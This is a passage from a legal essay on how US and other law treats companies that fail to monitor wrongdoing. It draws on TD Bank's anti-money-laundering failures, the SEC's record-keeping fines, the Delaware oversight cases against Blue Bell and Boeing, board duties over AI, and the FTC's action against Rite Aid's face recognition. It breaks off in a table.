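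The bank objected that the collective-knowledge instruction let the jury convict it for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. Bownes answered that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their departments. He also noted that the Supreme Court had already accepted disregard for a regulatory statute, and indifference to its requirements, as a definition of wilfulness.

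Flagrant indifference is a looser standard than wilful blindness, because a mere failure to check can count as evidence of guilt. But the bank's conduct was much worse than poor communication. A May 1983 memo had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the same obligation with the two head tellers. Employees thought McDonough's withdrawals were unusual and guessed that he was a bookie. In August 1984, investigators told the branch directly that his withdrawals were reportable. The branch still had time to report the latest one but did not.

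Jurors also heard testimony that one head teller had deliberately skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue from this that the conviction seems to rest on the ordinary rule that a company answers for its employees' crimes, and that collective knowledge contributed little. They are defence lawyers, and the opinion supports them only in part. Bownes relied on the evidence about the teller, but he also wrote that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The opinion does not show which reasoning the jurors followed, and they had acquitted the teller of aiding the bank's offence.

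### Adding up what employees know

Later courts have accepted collective knowledge more readily as proof of what a company knew than of what it intended. Nyquist and colleagues give the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, while a colleague who has never heard of the certificate knows of a conflict. If their knowledge is combined, the company knew that the certificate was false. But neither employee lied, and courts have generally refused to find a company guilty by combining the states of mind of innocent employees. A federal court in Pennsylvania, for instance, accepted in 1990 that a bank has the combined knowledge of its employees, but added that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". The English judge in the claim against HSBC reasoned in much the same way.

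A real case much like that example reached the federal appeals court in Washington in 2010. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a contractor, was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for companies with a stake in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the trial judge told jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information".

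The appeals court vacated the judgment. According to FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp* (2010), it held that the instruction conflicted with the statute's knowledge requirement, which is meant to keep accidental and even negligent breaches of contract from being treated as fraud. But the court thought the evidence could support a jury finding that SAIC had acted knowingly, because several employees knew about the overlapping work. The government could still try to prove its case by showing that an individual knew of the conflict, deliberately stayed ignorant of it or recklessly disregarded it.

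Accounts differ on whether prosecutors have since convicted a company of a wilful crime without a guilty employee. In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas & Electric exploded near San Francisco, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of five violations of the Pipeline Safety Act and of obstructing the investigation. Law Journal Newsletters (2016) reported that the government had won by relying on collective knowledge, without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. But Nyquist and colleagues cite the judge's final instructions, under which the jury could find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee did. Those instructions are better evidence of what the jury had to decide. The court had allowed the collective theory only earlier, when the company tried to have the indictment dismissed.

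The Justice Department has also become less interested in the theory. In its June 2025 guidelines on foreign bribery, it told prosecutors not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures", and in December 2025 senior officials said that a criminal case against a company should generally include enough evidence to charge an individual. A later administration could reverse this.

Even where courts accept the theory of collective knowledge, it is of limited use against a firm that does not monitor. The theory adds up what employees know, so there is nothing to add if no employee looked, and facts that sit unread in a computer are not obviously anybody's knowledge. It works best against a firm whose employees each noticed something but never told one another. Nyquist and colleagues report that courts are reluctant to let a company shield itself by intentionally keeping its departments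 apart, but a plaintiff would then have to prove the intention.

### The payments TD Bank did not screen

A statute can avoid this difficulty by requiring the firm to monitor activity. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must maintain an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and ongoing checks on customers. At a large bank, software screens payments against rules called scenarios, such as one that flags unusually large cash deposits. When a payment matches a scenario, the software raises an alert, which an analyst reviews. The bank reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

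TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme for almost ten years. The facts come mainly from the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in its plea. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's software failed to screen 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. The unscreened transactions numbered about 14.6 billion, worth $18.3 trillion, and included all domestic electronic transfers between banks and most checks. Most of this money was presumably legitimate. These figures imply that screened transactions were larger on average, at about $5,000 compared with about $1,250 for unscreened ones.

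In the terms used for AI agents, TD Bank had logging without adequate evaluation or incident review. It recorded its customers' payments but did not examine most of them. Some of its screening could hardly have found anything. After it started offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it added those payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged personal customers who received at least $10,000 or sent at least $9,000 within five business days, but Zelle users could move no more than $10,000 in any 30 days. In 2021, executives nevertheless told a regulator that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

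The bank added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. A scenario for detecting large cash deposits by businesses went offline around 2011, supposedly for recalibration, and stayed off for more than a decade. During that time, a group posing as a jewellery business deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering an alert, where the old scenario would have produced about 161 alerts.

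The main reason was money. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". Spending on the US anti-money-laundering programme was lower in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26 percent. At a 2019 budget meeting, executives postponed several monitoring projects and described them as "opportunities to reduce expenses". New scenarios were expensive because they produced alerts that somebody had to review. When managers considered changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries, they approved only those that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives".

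FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that managers in 2021 called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. TD Bank admits the facts in its guilty plea but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account, so this detail is weaker evidence than the budget figures.

### Warnings and chosen ignorance

The bank knew its programme had weaknesses. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million in penalties after failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. That year a regulator told it to develop procedures for adding new scenarios, but in 2020 the bank's own auditors found that it still had no such procedures. Three outside consultants identified further weaknesses between 2018 and 2021. Employees proposed screening domestic electronic transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, but managers rejected the proposals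 or did nothing.

One episode from 2018 is especially hard to explain as an oversight. Another US bank had settled with the Justice Department partly because it stopped checking whether its alert thresholds were too high, which involves examining payments just below the threshold to see whether any should have been reported. The TD Bank executive who later became its Bank Secrecy Act officer, the person responsible for daily compliance, assured a committee that TD Bank ran this check for each of its monitoring scenarios. But the bank had effectively stopped by the beginning of that year, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested one scenario out of about 40.

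Meanwhile, branch employees could see what was happening. Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through the bank, at times depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day into accounts in other people's names. He also gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. One branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (also quoted in Fortune, 2024). When an employee asked how the activity was not money laundering, a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". In all, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

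Most of this looks like neglect, but a few decisions come closer to the deliberate avoidance that wilful blindness requires. Branch employees could report unusual customers to head office, but by 2020 the understaffed team that handled the reports had a backlog. A manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting a particular customer unless the customer's behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Branches received this instruction about Sze's network, and several employees took it to mean that the bank considered the risk acceptable.

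The Bank Secrecy Act officer also received regular reports in 2020 that singled out companies in the network for buying unusually large amounts of bank checks. She said she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, her only comment on one report was to ask for it quarterly instead of monthly. FinCEN also states that she had staff remove a recommendation to "dig deeper for more individuals" from their draft briefing on money flowing to cash machines in Colombia.

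A prosecutor could have built a wilful blindness case on these decisions, but it would have been open to dispute. Telling branches to stop sending reports resembles Posner's landlord changing his route to work, except that a backlog could also explain the instruction. Reports could have gone unread through carelessness. A jury convinced that the officer had avoided the truth would still have had to decide whether she believed it highly probable that these particular customers were laundering money.

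### What the charges required

The Justice Department did not have to prove that. It filed separate charges against the bank and its US parent, and the charges differ in what somebody had to know. *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) charges the parent with causing the bank to lack an adequate programme and to file inaccurate cash reports. Over 500 reports on Sze's deposits did not name him as the person handing over the money. In the case against the bank, the Justice Department (2024) charged a single conspiracy with three aims: to go without an adequate programme, to file inaccurate reports and to launder money.

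| Charge | Conduct | State of mind | Must somebody have known of laundering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, criminal: inadequate programme | Causing the bank to lack an adequate programme | Knowing and wilful | No |
| Parent, criminal: inaccurate cash reports | Causing reports to omit who handed over the cash | Knowing, with the purpose of evading the reporting rules | No |
| Bank, criminal: the laundering part of the conspiracy | Agreeing to move criminal proceeds to Colombia | Intent to take part, knowing that the money came from crime | Yes |
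| Bank, civil: inadequate programme and missing or inaccurate reports | Failing to maintain the programme or file proper reports | Reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough | No |

The laundering part of the case against TD Bank depended on five branch employees who opened accounts and issued cash cards for launderers, often for bribes. According to the charge, one of them issued more than 20 cards knowing they were being used to move criminal proceeds to Colombia. A company is normally liable for an employee's crime only if the employee acted at least partly for its benefit, and an employee who takes bribes may be acting mainly for himself. Because TD Bank pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether these five had acted at least partly for the bank's benefit.

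The programme charge was for lacking an adequate programme, so the offence would have been complete even if no criminal had ever opened an account. The failure still had to be wilful, but the knowledge that mattered was about the programme, and the audit findings, rejected proposals and budget decisions were good evidence of that knowledge. The government had even less to prove in the civil case. FinCEN's order states that reckless disregard is enough for a wilful violation, and that the bank need not have known it was breaking the law.

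A statutory duty to monitor avoids several difficulties in the wilful blindness cases. It doesn't matter whether failing to look is a "deliberate action", because the statute requires the bank to look. The bank can also be liable without suspecting a particular customer. General knowledge that it was not screening most payments is enough, whereas general knowledge of counterfeits was not enough to make eBay liable for its sellers. Saving money is no excuse either, though it is the kind of business reason that Kleinfeld wanted to protect in *Heredia*. Prosecutors said the goal of TD Bank's conspiracy was to keep costs flat while the business grew.

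The penalty calculation followed the same logic, since it was based on the number of days the bank lacked a functional programme and not on the amount laundered. Monaco explained in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* that the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each such day, and that the department had never before sought the maximum daily penalty. The department counted every day from the beginning of 2014 to the end of October 2023, about 3,590 days, which comes to roughly $1.8 billion. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports a 20 percent reduction for partial cooperation and remediation, which brings the figure close to the actual criminal fine of $1.43 billion.

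TD Bank also forfeited $452 million to the Justice Department. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, of which the bank had to pay $757 million after credits for its other payments. Two bank regulators also imposed penalties, $450 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. After all credits, the total was about $3.1 billion.

A duty of this kind still leaves open how much monitoring is adequate. TD Bank had a compliance officer, written policies and screening software, and the Justice Department conceded that parts of its programme "appeared adequate on paper". The bank also reported some activity by Sze's network, though never Sze himself. But the gaps were so large and the warnings so frequent that it had little hope of defending the programme as a whole. A bank that screened 80 percent of its payments and had a documented reason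 for omitting the rest would be much harder to prosecute.

### Messages on unrecorded apps

US regulators have also fined banks and brokers for failing to keep records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, requires brokers to keep the business messages they send and receive for at least three years. This is easy enough when employees use company email, but many had moved to text messages and WhatsApp on their own phones, where the firms were not recording them.

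In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million over messages that its employees had sent in this way since at least 2018. The firm's policies prohibited the practice, but managing directors and supervisors did it too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and has similar record-keeping rules, fined the bank another $75 million. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC added $710 million against 11 financial institutions, many of them from the same banking groups. By late 2024 the SEC alone had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

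The regulators did not have to show that any of the messages concealed fraud or insider trading. A broker breaks the rule when it fails to keep a message that the rule covers, even if the message was harmless and the broker did not mean to lose it. On the ladder of fault, this is strict liability. The SEC also charged firms with failing to supervise their employees. That charge depends on whether the supervision was reasonable, but it did not require proof of hidden wrongdoing either.

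A rule this strict is useful in practice because, if the SEC had to prove what a missing message said, the firms that kept the worst records would be the safest from penalties. J.P. Morgan Securities had answered SEC subpoenas in other investigations without searching its employees' personal phones, so investigators may have missed evidence, and nobody can now say how much. The law on destroying evidence would not have covered most of these messages, because it generally applies only once a firm should expect litigation. The rule's disadvantage is that a firm can pay a large fine over messages that only arranged meetings with clients, and the size of the fine is weak evidence of whether anybody was harmed.

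The rule's text covers a broker's business communications regardless of who or what wrote them. It should therefore apply to messages that an AI agent sends to a broker's customers, and a broker that turned off the agent's message log would violate the rule as soon as the first such message was lost. The debt collection firm whose director stopped the transcripts is not a broker, so unless another law requires it to keep them, a plaintiff would have to show what the agent did and what the director knew.

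## Boards without safety reporting: Blue Bell and Boeing

Industry-specific statutes require banks and brokers to monitor and keep records. Company law also imposes a weaker duty on directors in every industry to make some attempt to learn whether their company is breaking the law or running into serious danger. The leading cases come from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders enforce the duty through an oversight claim, which alleges that directors or officers failed in bad faith to monitor the company.

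### Two ways to fail

The claim goes back to *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after government investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement because he thought the suit was likely to fail, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them.

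The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which, like the TD Bank case, arose from a bank's failure to report suspicious transactions. The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty, which Zurn (2026) quoted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. They may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they may have set up a system and then "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". The bank's directors won because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, even though this system had missed the violations.

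Both routes require bad faith. Delaware lets a company's charter protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause, but no charter can protect directors who act disloyally or in bad faith. *Stone* treated a failure of oversight as a kind of disloyalty, so the charter does not block the claim, but the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, is not enough. Allen also defended a demanding test because capable people might refuse to become directors if every corporate disaster could cost them their savings.

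Many of the remaining claims fail on procedural grounds. The right to sue belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. To bypass the board, a shareholder must usually show, with specific facts and before the ordinary exchange of evidence, that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially because they would probably be liable. Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the phrase as still accurate.

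### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company with annual sales of about $880 million, made almost only ice cream. Tests by South Carolina inspectors found the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* in two of its products on January 28, 2015, according to Fortune (2015). Health officials matched the strain to an unsolved outbreak at a Wichita hospital, where five patients who were already seriously ill had caught listeriosis and three had died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

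Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors after using a Delaware statute that lets shareholders inspect company records. The board's minutes became his best evidence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary of the case, VanHofwegen notes that managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that, according to Marchand, the minutes for that year mentioned none of them. When the board met on February 19, 2015, managers knew about the South Carolina tests, but the minutes again recorded no discussion of listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later, and the minutes first recorded a discussion of listeria two days after that.

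Blue Bell had a testing programme and an outside auditor for food safety, and its board met every month, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out. In their defence, the directors cited the company's safety manuals, its occasional compliance audits and regular government inspections, according to WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019). The lower court dismissed the suit because the board received reports on the company's operations.

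The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine. The manuals were for employees and the inspection results went to managers, but neither ensured that the board would hear of a problem. According to Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks*, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process for the full board to discuss food safety and no procedure for managers to pass reports to it. Strine considered safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. He wrote that a board must at least "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system for monitoring and reporting.

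A prosecutor would have struggled to prove wilful blindness against the same directors. Nobody had told them about the ten reports, and managers had passed on some favourable news about food safety, so they could hardly have believed it highly probable that the ice cream was contaminated. The oversight claim did not require such a belief. The directors knew what business they were in, and a court could infer bad faith from their failure to arrange any reporting about its main hazard. The claim is better suited to chosen ignorance than most of criminal law, because it can make a board liable for failing to arrange reporting even if the board never received a warning.

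The gaps in the minutes also helped the plaintiff, although missing records usually help the defendant. Courts expect a board to record its important discussions, so they may infer that a discussion did not happen if it is not in the minutes. The inference was provisional. The court allowed Marchand's suit to proceed on the facts he alleged, but it did not find that the directors had breached their duty.

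### Boeing's two lawsuits

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's shareholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes a board much like Blue Bell's. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. The audit committee handled risk, but mainly financial risk. Managers raised safety when they chose to, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to the board.

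After the first crash, the directors learned from press reports that the new software might be involved. The chief executive assured them that the aircraft was safe and invited them to an optional telephone briefing. In February 2019 the directors postponed an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second aircraft crashed the following month.

The judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, let the claim against the directors proceed on both of *Stone*'s routes. The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the board had allegedly failed to set up safety oversight before the first crash and then ignored warning signs before the second. Zurn also found evidence of bad faith because directors later told the press about safety measures that, according to the complaint, the board never took. This suggested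 that they knew what they should have been doing.

The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, require regular safety reports to the board, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

These reforms were tested in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers repairing rivets at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and never put them back. The workers on the job that day had no experience opening and closing door plugs, and they closed this one without an inspection and without recording the removal of the bolts. Regulators later identified 97 alleged failures to comply with manufacturing requirements.

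Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time, aircraft safety had been on the agenda of every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors had received reports on defective parts, inexperienced workers and poor record-keeping, and management's plans for dealing with each. In Zurn's view, these reports did not show continuing violations of law or a danger serious enough to require more from the directors. Zurn also noted that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the blowout.

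The second board was clearly more attentive than the first, and punishing it for a mechanic's error would amount to strict liability. But the two cases also show how little the doctrine requires once a reporting system exists. The directors were regularly told that manufacturing records were a problem, and the aircraft still left the factory without a record of the missing bolts. Shareholders who point to such reports must show that the directors knew their response was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that the board received no reports at all.

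### Officers

The Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's* (2023) that officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day, owe a similar duty. The suit was against the company's former global head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must gather information and report serious problems to his superiors, generally within his own area of responsibility. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem. Zurn quotes the court's explanation that courts presume directors and officers act in good faith when they choose how to respond to a warning.

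This extension matters for companies running AI agents, because the officer in charge of an agent is much closer to its logs than the board is. Blue Bell's directors could say that nobody had told them about the listeria reports, but the managers who received the reports could not. The procedural obstacles remain, however, because a claim against an officer still belongs to the company, and an independent board can usually decline to bring it.

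### Whom the duty protects

Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the people the company injures, so Boeing's $237.5 million settlement was paid to Boeing. The families of the crash victims had to rely on their own lawsuits and on the company's agreements with prosecutors. The latest agreement, in May 2025, required another $444.5 million for the families. Similarly, prosecutors charged Blue Bell under food law. According to Food Safety News' *Blue Bell’s CEO took a long road to criminal charges*, the company pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated ice cream and agreed to pay $17.25 million in fines and forfeiture. That kind of misdemeanour does not require proof that anybody knew of the contamination.

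If a company causes great harm to strangers but loses little itself, its shareholders have little to recover. The oversight claim protects the public only indirectly, by giving directors a reason to look for hazards that could cost the company money.

The duty is also strongest where the company may be breaking the law. Zurn quotes an earlier decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A board may take a commercial gamble, and judges are reluctant to second-guess that choice after it fails, but a board may not choose to break the law for profit. In 2022, a court considered a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software firm, after hackers broke into it and used its products to reach its customers. The court dismissed the suit and observed that, without a statute or regulation on the matter, deciding how much to spend on preventing such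 crimes is a business judgment. It added that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

*Marchand* narrows this divide, because listeria was both a legal problem and the main physical danger in Blue Bell's business. It is less clear how a court would treat a danger central to a company's business but not covered by any regulation.

English and German law require less fault, so a director who carelessly failed to set up reporting could breach their duty without acting in bad faith. Under the UK Companies Act 2006, directors must show reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a company cannot exempt them in advance from liability for negligence. German law requires management board members to act as prudent and conscientious managers. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, explain that German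 courts read this to include organising the company properly and monitoring it.

### Oversight of AI

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on directors' oversight of AI. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) wrote in May that the state's oversight doctrine was well developed but untested on AI. He expects *Marchand* to matter most where AI is central to a company's business or is put to high-risk use. He also argues that lawsuits over harm caused by AI should count as warnings to the boards of companies doing similar things. The warning would be strong if the verdict was against the company itself and weaker if it was against a competitor with a different product, because directors could then reasonably say that they thought their own system was safer.

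Petrin acknowledges that if managers could not have foreseen what an AI system would do, plaintiffs will find it hard to show that the managers neglected their duty by failing to prevent it. This objection is stronger against a claim that a board ignored a warning than against a claim that it set up no reporting. Blue Bell's directors, for example, could have asked for test results without foreseeing which factory would be contaminated.

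Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion, gives boards the fullest advice in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He tells directors to start by asking how their company uses AI to make money. If a bank uses it to screen loan applications, the directors should see the system at work as both the loan officer and the customer would. Strine would assign AI oversight to a committee that specialises in the company's industry, because audit committees are already busy with financial compliance. Boeing's experience before the first crash supports this recommendation.

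Strine goes further on a company's liability to people its AI injures, writing that the company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". He leans towards strict liability at first. But his proposal is about injury law and would not remove the requirement that shareholders prove bad faith when they sue directors.

Montagnani and Passador propose interpreting directors' existing duties through a standard they call "AI due care". Directors would need to know enough to question an AI system's purpose, data and effects, but would not have to read code. In one of their examples, a system trained on past performance gradually moves staff away from rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased, but a parliamentary inquiry later finds a pattern of exclusion, and nobody can reconstruct how the system was set up. The example shows why records matter, but a Delaware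 suit on those facts would probably fail unless the exclusion was illegal or the directors had made no attempt at oversight. Their paper also says the court in *Marchand* found that the directors had breached their duties, when it decided only whether the case could proceed.

Their argument about regulation is more promising for plaintiffs. The EU's AI Act requires documentation, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems, though it does not regulate boards directly. Where such rules apply, keeping an AI system's records is a matter of legal compliance, which Delaware courts expect boards to monitor. Without them, directors can more easily present the decision not to keep records as an ordinary choice about costs.

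Even a board that receives regular reports may not read them closely. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), an Australian court said that directors cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the volume of information they receive. Directors may use AI to help them work through it, the court said, but they must still understand the material and exercise their own judgment. Petrin thinks the decision may be the first to comment directly on directors' use of AI. Montagnani and Passador similarly warn that documentation can become a ritual that replaces judgment. Delaware's bad-faith test offers limited protection against this, since directors who receive a regular summary of their AI systems' performance will probably escape liability even if it omits the worst failures, provided they do not know about the omission.

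## AI users that did not test: Rite Aid and New York employers

The duties of banks, brokers and directors predate AI. In 2023 two American regulators took action on companies' use of untested AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a face-recognition system that mistook innocent shoppers for thieves. New York City began requiring employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias every year.

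Employees usually took the final step, such as asking a shopper to leave, so neither kind of software was fully an AI agent. But like companies that deploy agents, these companies had to choose whether to find out how often their software went wrong.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face recognition to keep suspected shoplifters out of its stores. The details are allegations from the complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in federal court that December. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them.

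Rite Aid and its vendors built a database of "persons of interest", many of whom the company believed had stolen from a store or tried to. Each entry, called an enrolment, held a photograph and, where Rite Aid knew them, the person's name, year of birth and alleged offence. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Many of the pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones, and they were often blurred or badly lit.

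Cameras in the participating stores photographed everyone who came in. The software compared each face with the database and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received a phone alert with both photographs and an instruction. For most entries in the database, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

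### The missing tests

Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before installing it. It also did not ask the first vendor whether anyone else had, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. The company ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were wrong. When it switched to a second vendor, it again obtained no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

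Rite Aid learned little more once the system was running. The first vendor's software could not record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's software let employees label an alert a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, however, they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. Employees were also supposed to check a shopper's identity by calling out the name in the database, but most enrolments did not include a name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to an enrolment without a name.

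As a result, the error rate is unknown. Employees recorded thousands of false matches in those eight months despite leaving most outcomes blank, and the FTC found further signs of error in the times and locations of the alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one individual could not plausibly have caused both. A single enrolment produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country.

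In the worst example, employees in the Bronx enrolled someone in May 2020. By July the system had produced more than 1,000 alerts for that person, nearly 5 percent of all its alerts in that period. Over 99 percent of the alerts for that person came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of them, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", the enrolment stayed active.

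Distance alone does not prove an error, since a shoplifter can travel 100 miles. But Rite Aid already had logs that showed the pattern and did not evaluate them, much as TD Bank left payments unscreened. A simple search for people who had apparently visited stores on both coasts within a day would have identified some of the worst enrolments.

### The shoppers

Employees followed people around stores, searched them, accused them of theft in front of friends or family, and called the police on them. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset. Some shoppers left without medicines they had come to buy. The system also matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before realising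 the mistake.

Rite Aid's face recognition probably burdened some racial groups more than others. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40 percent of the stores with face recognition were. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. Rite Aid never checked whether the system made more mistakes with some groups than with others, so the scores are only indirect evidence that it did.

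Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement quoted by Supermarket News, it described the system as a pilot programme in "a limited number of stores" and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC alleged that the practice had lasted at least seven years and that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Both accounts of the timing could be true, since the company could have stopped because of the press and before the investigation. Seven years is a long time for a pilot, but the FTC's figures are consistent with "a limited number of stores". They imply that the system was in fewer than 300 stores at the time of the 900 alerts, a small share of a chain that still had more than 2,000 in 2023.

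### Why the FTC did not have to prove knowledge

The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This test does not depend on what the company knew, believed or intended.

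The first two conditions were fairly easy to meet. Being searched or publicly accused of theft is a serious injury, and shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid did not tell them about and had instructed employees not to reveal. The third condition might have been harder. The complaint asserts in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, without estimating how much theft the system prevented. Because Rite Aid settled, nobody had to produce that estimate.

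The charge was that Rite Aid had used the technology "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk of false matches. This is close to a charge of negligence, so the company's failure to test was evidence against it, whereas in a case that required proof of knowledge, that failure might have helped its defence.

A wilful blindness case would have been much harder to prove. Rite Aid knew that false matches occurred, and one executive told a vendor that a single picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day. But this was mostly general knowledge, like eBay's knowledge of counterfeits. A prosecutor would have had to show that somebody believed it highly probable that a particular alert was wrong, and without an error rate, nobody had much basis for believing that. The missing error rate helped the FTC's case, however. The FTC argued that because Rite Aid had not tracked its results,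 it had no "reasonable basis to believe that any given match alert was likely to be accurate", yet it kept telling employees to act on the alerts.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid knew about its "longstanding problems" with false matches. It gave this as one of its reasons for expecting further violations, which supported its request for an injunction. Knowledge was not part of the definition of unfairness.

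The theory does not tell other companies in advance how much testing is reasonable. The FTC also listed many failures together, including poor photographs and untrained staff, so the case does not establish that failing to test would be unfair by itself.

### What the order required

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected for the system and any models or algorithms derived from them. If it used any other automated biometric surveillance, or returned to face recognition after the ban, it would have to monitor the system in all the ways it had neglected.

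| Activity | What Rite Aid had done, according to the FTC | What the order required for a future system |
|---|---|---|
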